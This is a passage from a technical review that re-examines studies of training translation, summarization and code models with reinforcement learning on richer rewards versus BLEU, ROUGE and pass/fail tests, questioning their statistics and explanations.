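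With token rewards, the xCOMET-trained model beat both BLEU-trained models in five of seven comparisons, scoring 0.27 to 0.88 points above the better of the two. It lost narrowly in German-English and clearly in English-German on WMT18, where it also scored below the model that was only fine-tuned.

The team's significance test put the token-trained model in the top group on BLEU in all five settings where it won. The same test separated two German-English models that were only 0.02 points apart, so a model can land in a higher group without being meaningfully better. The tables also give a single score per setting, with no spread across random seeds.

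In the five NLLB comparisons, training on sentence-level xCOMET changed BLEU by at most 0.06 points. Sentence-level xCOMET scores lie between 0 and 1, whereas the token rewards go up to 8 per token. The team reports one learning rate for its PPO runs, so part of the gap in results between sentence and token rewards may come from the token rewards producing larger updates. A higher learning rate might have produced larger updates with the sentence rewards too.

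### The severity map and the length of the output

Turning error labels into numbers requires a severity map, and the team compared five of them on English-French:

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 45.44 | 60.43 |
| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 45.68 | 60.67 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41.47 | 59.74 |
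| The team's graded map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 46.58 | 60.07 |
| Graded map, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 45.89 | 60.10 |

Every map ranks the labels sensibly, yet BLEU ranges over five points. The team concludes that gradual steps between grades help and abrupt ones destabilize training. Training on sentence-level BLEU scored 45.77 on this test set, so three of the five maps would have produced no reversal, and a fourth would have led by only 0.12. The main comparison uses the map that scored highest and reports that same test score, 46.58. Choosing the best of five maps gives xCOMET an advantage in French that BLEU did not have, though it does not affect the WMT24 results in the same way.

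All the values in the team's map are positive, which could matter because adding any token raises the total. Ten correct tokens earn 80 points. Adding two critically wrong tokens raises the total to 82, although the average per token falls from 8 to 6.8. The sentence reward built from severity scores uses the average, so it would penalize this padding. Moving from sentence to token rewards therefore changes how length affects the reward, as well as how dense the reward is.

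*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* argues that PPO's clipping keeps long outputs from building up disproportionate rewards. But clipping limits how far one update can move the probabilities. It does not remove the reward for adding another token, and many small updates can still add up.

The translations can't have become much longer than the references, or BLEU would have dropped. If a model adds 10% more tokens and none of them match, each precision falls by about 9%, and so does BLEU. But a small increase in length could have raised BLEU, which penalizes outputs that are shorter than the references. Suppose Tower's translations after token-level BLEU training were 1.7% shorter than the references, giving a brevity penalty of 0.983. Matching the references' length with the same precision would raise BLEU from 46.13 to 46.92, which is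 xCOMET's entire lead. The paper doesn't report output lengths, so this is only a possibility, but counting tokens could settle it.

The reversed graded map partly controls for length, since it penalizes every extra token by at least 1. Training with it gave a BLEU score 0.69 points lower than training with the team's map, which is consistent with a length effect. However, the reversed map also moves the largest step in reward from between correct and minor to between major and critical, which could also explain the drop. Subtracting 8 from every value in the team's map would be a cleaner test, because the resulting map of 0, −4, −6 and −7 keeps all the steps and removes the reward for length.

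### The fall in chrF

Token-level xCOMET training lowered chrF from 67.59 to 60.07 in English-French and from 67.69 to 61.17 in French-English, while BLEU rose in both. The team attributes the drop in chrF to xCOMET rewarding meaning, which may lead the model to choose good wordings that share fewer characters with the reference.

This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because a different choice of words should lower BLEU too. Under the standard MQM weights, BLEU and all four neural metrics stayed within 0.1 points of the fine-tuned model's scores, while chrF dropped by seven. Length can't easily explain the drop either, since chrF fell to about 60 whether the map rewarded or penalized extra tokens. Simple policy gradient with token rewards also gave a chrF of 60.60. chrF dropped by nearly the same amount in every token-level xCOMET run on these data while the other metrics barely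 changed, which looks more like a difference in how someone computed chrF for those runs, such as different settings or text processing. That is a guess, but rescoring the saved outputs would check it.

The team examined sentences where chrF fell and xCOMET rose, and found that people preferred the token-trained versions. In one, chrF fell from 63.4 to 59.7 while the human rating rose from 75 to 84. These sentences come from the German WMT24 test, where Tower's overall chrF was higher with token training (65.63) than with the averaged sentence reward (63.76). They show that chrF can be wrong about single sentences, but they don't explain the French drop.

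### Human ratings

Two professional translators rated 200 English-German translations from WMT18 on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared two models trained on xCOMET, one with a reward for each token and the other with a single reward for each sentence. The first translator gave the token-level model an average of 66.9 and the sentence-level model 66.8. The second gave them 56.1 and 57.6. The token-level model had scored clearly higher on automatic metrics on this test set, with a BLEURT score of 77.60 against 76.72. Either the metrics overstate the improvement or 200 sentences are too few to detect it.

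Token training has a clearer advantage in the ratings for Tower on WMT24, at 82.6 against 80.3, with larger gains on longer texts. A model trained with sentence rewards on short inputs and token rewards on long ones scored 45.96 BLEU, below the 46.92 from token rewards on all inputs, so the BLEU gain does not come from long inputs alone.

Neither set of ratings includes a model trained on BLEU. They compare two ways of using xCOMET, so they can't show whether the xCOMET-trained models, which score higher on BLEU, also translate better than models trained on BLEU.

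### Density against meaning

Taking sentence-level BLEU training as the baseline, the average changes in BLEU over the seven comparisons are:

| | One reward per sentence | A reward for each token |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | baseline | −0.08 |
| xCOMET | −0.29 | +0.38 |

Scoring each word without adding new information did not help, which agrees with the theory of reward shaping and with the results of Wu and colleagues. Using a better judge of quality to score whole sentences did not raise BLEU either, which counts against the view that good judgment alone raises the target metric. BLEU improved only when a better judge scored each word, perhaps because xCOMET identifies which words are wrong, while changes in partial BLEU only redistribute a score that the training algorithm already had.

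Other methods also assign credit within a translation. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) trains token-level reward models on pairs of translations that begin identically, so the preference applies to the point where they diverge. *PAMT* (2026) adds a reward to GRPO for each step of the model's response, based on how much that step makes the reference translation more predictable, and spreads it evenly over the step's tokens. The total of these step rewards differs between outputs, so they too can change which output is best.

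Another reason not to credit density itself is that, with exact gradients and no discounting, a model would learn the same thing whether it received its points word by word or in one sum at the end, provided that later words don't change the points for earlier ones. Scoring each word separately helps only by reducing noise. This condition holds only roughly for xCOMET, which processes the whole translation before it marks any errors. To test whether density matters, a team could add up the severity points of all the tokens and give the total at the last word. If BLEU still rose as much, the cause would be the new total, including any points it gives for length. If the gain disappeared, knowing which words were wrong would be the better explanation.

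## Summarization: learned rewards and ROUGE

Summarization is a harder setting for the reversal than translation, because a summarizer has to choose what to say as well as how to say it. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) combined the likelihood loss with reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and many later teams adopted this recipe. Some then replaced ROUGE with a richer reward. Five studies test the reversal directly by reporting ROUGE scores for comparable models trained on each reward.

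### ROUGE scores under each reward

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) learns a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. This reward scores a summary against the article and needs no reference summary. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) tries two rewards. One is ROUGE-L with extra weight on salient words, which a separate model rates as likely answers to a question about the text. The other measures whether each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference.

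*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore as the reward. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) rewarded summaries of radiology reports for reporting the same medical findings as the reference. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a larger language model list the topics of the source documents and of the summary, and rewarded similarity between the two lists.

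The ROUGE-L scores on the test sets were:

| Richer reward | Data | Before tuning | Tuned on ROUGE | Tuned on the richer reward | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | CNN/Daily Mail news | not given | 38.5 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Salience-weighted ROUGE | CNN/Daily Mail news | 36.07 | 36.66 | 37.00 | not tested |
| Entailment | CNN/Daily Mail news | 36.07 | 36.66 | 36.44 | 37.13 |
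| BERTScore | Gigaword news sentences | 40.77 | 42.73 | 41.73 | 42.95 |
| BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail news | 29.46 | 33.89 | 30.96 | 33.61 |
| Factual accuracy | Stanford radiology | 46.6 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Factual accuracy | Rhode Island radiology | 52.2 | 55.7 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| Topics | Multi-News | 15.03 | 19.19 | 18.97 | 21.55 |
| Topics | Multi-XScience | 13.47 | 18.07 | 16.26 | 18.15 |

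Training on the richer reward alone raised ROUGE-L in all eight comparisons with a known starting score, but it beat training on ROUGE in only one of nine comparisons. Training on both rewards beat training on ROUGE alone in four of seven.

The one clear win for a richer reward used alone came from the salience-weighted version of ROUGE. Training on it gave higher ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores than training on plain ROUGE-L, by 0.25 to 0.37 points. The differences were statistically significant on the test articles, though Pasunuru and Bansal report no repeated training runs. This reward still counts matching words, but it gives a name more weight than "the". SIMILE also favoured words that carry meaning. Both rewards stay fairly close to the target metric but put more weight on content words, which may be why they improved scores on that metric.

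Pasunuru and Bansal also found that using ROUGE-L as the reward improved all the metrics more than using ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. If this holds, training on one overlap score can improve another more than training on that other score directly, much as Shen and colleagues found with BLEU and edit rate.

Their largest gap appeared on DUC-2002, an older set of news articles on which they tested the models without further training. The model trained on both new rewards scored 35.52 ROUGE-L, and the one trained on ROUGE scored 32.72. They attribute the gap to better transfer of salience and entailment skills. Summary length is another possible cause. Their entailment reward multiplies the score by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's, with no upper limit, so it encourages longer summaries. DUC-2002 references are about 100 words long, longer than most CNN/Daily Mail references, so longer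 summaries would match more of their text.

BERTScore, which replaces exact matching, did worse than ROUGE as a reward on both datasets. Adding a likelihood loss to each reward narrowed the gap from 1.00 to 0.43 points on Gigaword and from 2.93 to 1.79 on CNN/Daily Mail. This supports the suggestion that a likelihood loss keeps the wording conventional, but BERTScore still did worse. Li, Lei and colleagues also report that the BERTScore-trained model's high ROUGE-L during training did not carry over well to the test set. That counts against the idea that a reward accepting many wordings generalizes better, at least for this reward.

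The radiology reward measures something more important than ROUGE does, but more coarsely. On the Stanford reports, it is the share of nine findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, on which the summary matches the reference, so it has only ten possible values. Two summaries with the same findings get the same reward, however they are worded. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the score of the model's most likely summary as a baseline, so the model learned nothing from this reward when a sample tied with that summary. Ties can therefore be at least as much of a problem for a reward based on meaning as for an overlap score.

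### Why mixtures do better

Li, Xu and colleagues used the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as their ROUGE reward. Adding the topic reward raised that same score from 21.61 to 23.40 on Multi-News, the largest gain from mixing rewards, and from 17.43 to 17.71 on Multi-XScience, a set of scientific abstracts. Each figure averages two training runs, each evaluated three times.

But a model trained to imitate the Multi-News references scored 23.18, also well above the ROUGE-trained one. Both reward-trained models had started from a general-purpose model with half a billion parameters that had not learned from those references. The network could evidently have reached a much higher ROUGE score than it did through direct optimization, and many changes to the training might have closed some of that gap. The comparison would be more informative if both runs had started from the model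 trained by imitation.

The topic score also improves ROUGE without training. When Li, Xu and colleagues drew eight summaries from the untuned model and kept the one with the best topic score, the geometric mean of ROUGE on Multi-News rose from 14.31 to 15.92. Like the weaker translation models, this small summarizer probably made obvious errors, such as missing a main topic, and correcting those raises ROUGE as well as the topic score.

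The mix of rewards can also change during training. *MaxIM* (2026) starts with a full-weight reward for informative summaries, to get the model past stretches where the task reward gives little guidance. It then lowers that weight to zero, so the last updates follow only the task reward. The same order worked best in the earlier example with three outputs. The ablations measure accuracy, satisfaction and contradictions rather than ROUGE, so they do not test the reversal. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) compares ways of combining several rewards, but judges them mainly with UniEval, a learned metric.

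### Better summaries with lower ROUGE

People often preferred the summaries that had lost some overlap with the references. The reward that Böhm and colleagues learned had a rank correlation of 0.505 with human ratings of summaries it had not trained on, compared with between 0.26 and 0.29 for the ROUGE variants. The rated summaries included the human references, which get a perfect ROUGE score when compared with themselves, however readers rate them. If the ROUGE correlations included those references, they may understate how closely ROUGE tracks human ratings of machine-written summaries.

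They then trained a system that picks sentences from an article and rewrites them. Reinforcement learning changed only the picking, so the reward affected which content was chosen but not how it was rewritten. Replacing ROUGE with the learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 and ROUGE-2 from 17.8 to 17.4. Three readers judged summaries of 20 articles and gave the ROUGE-trained system an average of 1.75 out of 3 and the learned-reward system 2.20. They rated the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained one higher for 15%. Repetition was part of the reason, as six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries.

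Li, Lei and colleagues found a similar preference with more data. Crowdworkers compared summaries of 500 Gigaword sentences and judged the BERTScore-trained model's summary more relevant in 45% of cases, against 27% for a model trained on ROUGE and likelihood. On CNN/Daily Mail the margin was smaller, 49% against 39%. There, 67% of the ROUGE model's five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22% of the BERTScore model's. These are real improvements, but they don't show that training on BERTScore raises ROUGE more than training on ROUGE does.

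### ROUGE loses touch with people as the model improves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a reward model fitted to almost 65,000 human comparisons. They did not train a model on ROUGE with reinforcement learning, so they did not directly test whether training on the learned reward improves ROUGE more than training on ROUGE itself.

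Instead they compared ROUGE with their reward models by best-of-n sampling, using up to 2,048 summaries per post from a model trained on human-written summaries. Human-judged quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than by any of their reward models. Since best-of-n involves no training, the difference must come from ROUGE being a worse measure of quality. The experiment could not have shown that selecting by a reward model raises ROUGE more than selecting by ROUGE does, because selecting by ROUGE always picks the sample with the highest ROUGE.

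Training on human feedback changed ROUGE only a little. On Reddit posts, the feedback models scored slightly lower than the supervised models when each always chose its most likely next word, and higher when both sampled more randomly. On news articles, which neither kind of model had trained on, the feedback models scored higher. Their summaries were also longer, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The larger feedback model averaged 175 characters per article and its supervised counterpart 127, while the reference summaries averaged 314.

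Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE preferred the same summary as a human labeler when both summaries came from the same model:

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE and a labeler | Reward model and a labeler | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained on feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

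Guessing would give 50%, so ROUGE was useless for choosing between two summaries from the feedback model. The labelers also agreed with each other less, which suggests that the summaries had become closer in quality, and this accounts for some of the fall. But the reward model kept about three fifths of its advantage over guessing.

One plausible reason is that ROUGE gives low scores to bad failures, such as summaries that miss the point of the post, because they share few words with the reference. Once training has removed most of these failures, the remaining differences in overlap mostly reflect wording and emphasis.

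### Many good summaries, one reference

Unlike a translator, who has to convey everything in the source, a summarizer leaves most of it out. Suppose an article contains ten facts worth reporting and a summary has room for three. If two writers each choose three at random, they will share 0.9 facts on average and none in 29% of cases. Real writers agree more because some facts matter more than others, but two good summaries can still differ in content as well as wording. Most large datasets have only one reference summary per article.

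Differences in wording lower the overlap further. In one example from Li, Lei and colleagues, a model summarized a cycling report as "verbrugghe takes victory in tour de romandie prologue stage" and got a ROUGE-L of 81.79. Another model wrote "wins" instead of "takes" and got 70.10, although the facts are the same. BERTScore fell only from 91.56 to 91.41.

The single reference may not be a good summary. In CNN/Daily Mail, the references are the highlights that news sites print beside an article. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the article's first three sentences higher than the highlights, at 6.23 versus 5.54 out of 7 on average. They examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that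 was not in the article. To match such a reference fully, a summarizer must leave out the same points and guess the same additions.

Training for factual accuracy can lower ROUGE. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained four language models with DPO on pairs of summaries that two factuality metrics ranked the same way. For every model on both datasets, scores on AlignScore, a separate factuality metric, rose and ROUGE-L fell. For BART, an older summarization model, AlignScore on short news summaries rose from 61.9 to 86.6 while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. They did not train a model on ROUGE for comparison.

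Ye and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because some references contain invented details, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The trained models also became more cautious about what they included, which can lower overlap even with a perfectly accurate reference. In ChatGPT's comparisons of overall quality, the summaries from before the factuality training won in seven of eight settings because they gave more detail.

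Length also affects ROUGE. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) notes that references much shorter than the models' summaries lower overlap scores. ROUGE can also favour longer summaries. Böhm and colleagues had readers rate three systems that only extract sentences, and the ratings ranked them in the reverse order of their ROUGE-L scores. The system with the highest ROUGE-L, 37.8, produced the longest summaries and got the lowest rating, 1.66. The one trained on human ratings had a ROUGE-L of 36.5 and a rating of 2.52. These systems differ in design as well as reward, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the reward caused.

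Radiology summaries vary less because they report a limited range of findings in conventional language. Overlap with the reference should therefore be more closely linked to quality, and the results of Zhang and colleagues fit this. On the Stanford reports, training on ROUGE alone raised the factual accuracy score from 55.9 to 63.2, nearly three quarters of the improvement from rewarding accuracy directly. But ROUGE can reward a dangerous mistake. When the reference reports a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), a summary beginning "no pneumothorax is observed" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct summary in different words gets 0.44.

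## Code and mathematics: when the simple target is correctness itself

Passing a thorough set of tests is much closer to what people want from a program than a high BLEU or ROUGE score is to what they want from a text. It is also a coarser measure, because a program that fails one test in a hundred gets the same zero as one that does not run. Mathematics problems with known answers have a similar target, where a program called a verifier marks each final answer right or wrong. A richer reward can add detail to these targets, but it can hardly measure success more accurately than they do, except where the tests or the verifier give wrong results. More accurate measurement is therefore unlikely to explain why richer rewards work here.

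The coarseness does the most harm on hard problems, where every program in a group can fail and leave the model nothing to learn from, as happened with 92% of groups in the earlier three-output example. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO on pass/fail rewards and found that rewards were typically identical within 60% to 70% of groups.

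Engineers have three main ways to fill this gap. They can reward the share of tests that a program passes,

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y)$$

where $K$ is the number of tests and $s_k(y)$ is 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 otherwise. They can use a learned model's score. Or they can add a richer reward to the pass/fail result, so that it supplements the target instead of replacing it.

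Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes leaves the best outputs the same as under pass/fail, because only a program that passes every test scores 1. A learned score, by contrast, can rank a wrong program above a right one. The share of tests passed also separates programs that tie under pass/fail, but it changes the size of the gaps between scores. Fixing the last bugs in a program that passes 95 of 100 tests raises the reward by 1 under pass/fail and by only 0.05 under the share of tests.

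### Rewarding the share of tests passed

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, replaced pass/fail entirely with the share of tests passed. They trained three open models on about 3,500 Python problems and tested them on 403 others. The models wrote 16 programs per problem, and every run lasted 768 updates with the same settings apart from the reward. The scores, in percent, were:

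| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail reward | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass/fail reward | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 hardly differed between the two rewards in three comparisons, and in the fourth it was 2.2 points lower when the reward was the share of tests passed. Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs is correct, was lower with that reward in all four. Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding the share of tests passed brings no reliable gain, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim. In a problem-by-problem comparison of the models in the first row, the pass/fail model solved 15 test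 problems that the other model missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The lower pass@16 in all four comparisons is more convincing, though they share the same test problems and the paper reports no repeated runs.

In the first comparison, training on the share of tests passed was clearly ahead early on, and then training on pass/fail caught up. The proxies that Razin and colleagues trained showed the same pattern. The early lead was smaller under RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that this division magnifies small differences among partly correct programs when fully correct ones are rare.

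Switching the reward from the share of tests passed to pass/fail after 256 updates gave a pass@1 of 40.6 and a pass@16 of 57.8, practically the same as using pass/fail throughout. In the example with three outputs, by contrast, such a switch beat either reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help here either, with scores of 40.4 and 55.3.

### Partial credit that cancels out

The share of tests did supply the detail it promised. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether the extra detail moved the model towards correct programs. They took 392 problems on which all 16 of the model's programs had failed, obtained a correct program $y^*$ for each from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and made one small training update on the failed programs. They then measured the change in the probability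 of $y^*$. For a small step $\eta$ this is approximately

$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y^*)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_{i=1}^{16}A_i\,\bigl\langle\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i),\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*)\bigr\rangle$$

where $A_i$ is GRPO's rescaled reward for program $y_i$. The inner product measures how far raising the probability of $y_i$ also raises that of $y^*$. Since the $A_i$ sum to zero, the update helps only if the programs that pass more tests also have larger inner products with the correct one. The measured changes clustered tightly around zero, so on average they hardly did.

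Each problem has many correct programs, so the probe might miss progress towards one other than $y^*$. As a comparison, the team added a rewritten copy of $y^*$ to each group, and the probability of $y^*$ then rose noticeably. Such a rise would be hard to avoid, because the copy closely resembles $y^*$.

Li and colleagues looked at one program at a time and found that some updates raised the probability of $y^*$ and others lowered it. This mixture is weak evidence against the reward, because attempts at the same problem probably have much in common. Lowering the probability of any below-average attempt will therefore often lower that of the correct program too, whichever reward is used to compute the average.

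Their analysis of the errors is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 compared each failed program with the correct one and separated near misses from programs that used a different algorithm, were tuned to the tests or ran too slowly. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36% of those, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best near miss. For example, one problem was to find the product of all the other numbers for each position in a grid, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it run out of time. A program closer to the right method had a logical error, passed fewer tests and received a lower reward.

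In 57% of the 392 groups, training would have reinforced a program with a wrong approach while discouraging a near miss. This figure depends heavily on the judge, and was 22% to 27% with GPT-5.4, depending on the instructions. The 36% figure varied less, from 29% to 37% across judges and instructions. Even so, in most groups the best near miss passed at least as many tests as the best program with a wrong approach.

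None of this explains why pass@16 fell, because pass/fail produces no update in groups where every program fails. Rewarding the share of tests passed could do harm by reinforcing wrong approaches in those groups, or it could do harm in groups that contain a correct program. Suppose one of 16 programs is correct, seven pass 90% of the tests and eight pass none. Under pass/fail, GRPO gives the correct program a rescaled reward of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Under the share of tests, the correct program gets 1.19 and each of the seven incomplete ones gets 0.97. Training then reinforces each incomplete program almost as strongly as the correct one.

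### Half credit for one of two instructions

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit in a simpler setting, prompted by their theory that a model can stall on mediocre outputs. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and added two instructions to each, such as starting the answer with a verb. An answer was correct only if it followed both, much as a program is correct only if it passes every test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO either on this target, with one point for following both instructions and nothing otherwise, or instead on a reward that gave half a point for each instruction followed.

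When the untuned model followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward let it learn both. When the untuned model followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let the model follow the easier instruction with probability $p_e$ and the harder one with probability $p_h$, independently, and let a separate logit $v$ control $p_h$. The expected reward is $(p_e+p_h)/2$ with half credit and $p_e\,p_h$ with the strict reward, so

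$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{half}}}{\partial v}=\tfrac12\,p_h(1-p_h),\qquad \frac{\partial J_{\text{strict}}}{\partial v}=p_e\,p_h(1-p_h)$$

The strict reward therefore teaches the harder instruction faster whenever the model follows the easier one more than half the time. It is 1.8 times as fast at $p_e=0.9$ but a fifth as fast at $p_e=0.1$, where it may provide no guidance if there are few samples. In this calculation, half credit never prevents the model from learning the harder instruction. In a real network, following the two instructions depends on shared parameters, so answers that follow only the easier one can displace other answers.

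Starting probabilities alone don't determine whether partial credit helps, however. Shang and colleagues also found cases where one instruction was much easier than the other, and the model learned both quickly with half credit while the strict reward failed. The effect of partial credit must also depend on how the requirements interact, which can't be inferred from the number of tests passed.

### Correcting for the number of easy tests

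Test suites contain many easy tests and few hard ones. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming tasks, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the untuned Qwen3-8B's programs passed each one. The share of tests passed is therefore a poor measure of whether a program passes the hard tests, which it must also pass to be fully correct.

Wang and colleagues correct for this in a method called VeRPO. They give each test $j$ the weight

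$$w_j=\frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)},\qquad \hat N(\rho_j)=\sum_{k}e^{-(\rho_j-\rho_k)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass test $j$. The numerator favours hard tests. The denominator roughly counts the tests of similar difficulty, with $\sigma$ setting how similar they must be, so a hundred easy tests together count for little more than one. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) A program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

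Their own example has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95%, and 10 hard ones with a pass rate of 20%:

| Program | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Share of tests | Weighted by difficulty only | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.82 | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.9 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone still favours program A, because there are so many easy tests. The VeRPO weights favour B, but B may not be closer to a correct program, since it fails half of the easy tests.

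The bias comes from easy tests that some programs fail, especially when those programs fail many at once and so lose a large part of their score. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to easy tests raising the average a program has to beat. That can't be the whole reason, because a test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward and cancels when the average is subtracted.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten samples per problem and up to four attempts in each, showing the model the test results between attempts. VeRPO adds the weighted credit to a pass/fail reward that shrinks by 5% with each attempt. The pass@1 scores, also with up to four attempts, were:

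| Reward | Role of the richer reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail (GRPO) | none | 31.61 | 30.50 | 60.91 |
| Share of tests | replaces the target | 29.41 | 29.64 | 59.45 |
| VeRPO weights | replaces the target | 37.62 | 31.14 | 62.12 |
| Pass/fail, shrinking with each attempt | none | 34.68 | 30.64 | 61.58 |
| The same plus share of tests | supplements the target | 35.75 | 32.00 | 61.23 |
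| The same plus VeRPO weights | supplements the target | 40.44 | 33.07 | 62.52 |

The often-quoted gain of 8.83 points is full VeRPO's lead over plain GRPO on Codeforces, a set of contest problems. VeRPO without partial credit gained 3.07 of those points, so partial credit accounts for at most 5.76. The team's training curves also show GRPO ending at about 34% on Codeforces and VeRPO at about 40%, which would make the whole lead about six points.

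The third row is the clearest reversal for code. The model trained on the VeRPO weights instead of pass/fail passed all of a problem's tests more often than either model trained on pass/fail. Its lead over the better of those two was 2.94 points on Codeforces and between 0.50 and 0.93 on the other four benchmarks. The smaller leads could easily be chance, since there are no repeated runs.

Both studies found that rewarding the unweighted share of tests passed was no better overall than pass/fail. They disagree about reweighting, but by less than one would expect from the 8.83 figure. VeRPO's average lead over GRPO was 3.12 points with several attempts per problem, but only 1.26 with a single attempt, the setting that Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also set their weights differently, sorting the tests into three levels of difficulty before training, while Wang and colleagues recalculated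 the weights for every group and corrected for the number of similar tests. In a repeat with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO raised the average score from 52.33 to 55.86, so its advantage is not confined to one model.

### Learned scores for code and software agents

A learned reward did worse than pass/fail in the same study. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model for code. With one attempt per problem, the model scored on average 0.92 points lower than with pass/fail training. With several attempts, training collapsed after about 190 updates. They attribute this to programs unlike any the reward model had seen, which it could not score reliably.

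*FLARE* (2026) adds a learned score to the pass/fail result. Its agents repair real software, which can take dozens of steps, so a single verdict at the end gives little idea of what went wrong. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B as a generative reward model, which writes a diagnosis instead of just a number. It labels each step as safe, a minor error or a critical error, names one of 16 error types and explains the problem. Much of its training data came from failed attempts that a larger pipeline had compared with the correct repair, so its scores carry information that pass/fail lacks.

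A formula turns each diagnosis into a number $r_t$, positive for a safe step and negative for an error. The penalty grows when the agent repeats itself, so the fifth occurrence of an error counts eleven times as much as the first, other things being equal. The total reward for an attempt of $T$ steps is

$$R=R_{\text{pass/fail}}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Averaging over steps avoids rewarding an agent for taking more steps. The formula doesn't guarantee that a successful attempt outscores a failed one, because penalties for repeated errors can exceed the point for passing. Every token in an attempt also receives the same rescaled reward, so the training algorithm can't distinguish the wrong steps from the right ones.

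The control run used the same starting model, data, number of samples and optimizer, with pass/fail as the only reward:

| Benchmark | Pass/fail only | Pass/fail plus step scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.40 | 60.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.63 | 31.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.00 | 44.67 |
| SWE-Compass | 24.05 | 28.50 |
| Average | 37.77 | 41.24 |

The consistent direction is encouraging, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified is 14 of 500 tasks, and the comparison rests on one score for each reward and benchmark. No run used the step scores alone, and none shuffled those scores among attempts at the same task. Without the shuffled run, we can't rule out that the gain came from breaking ties between failed attempts rather than from the diagnoses.

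Before training, the team checked the step scores on 18,000 attempts. A randomly chosen successful attempt outscored a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time. The two attempts could come from different tasks, whereas training compares attempts at the same task, so the figure may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

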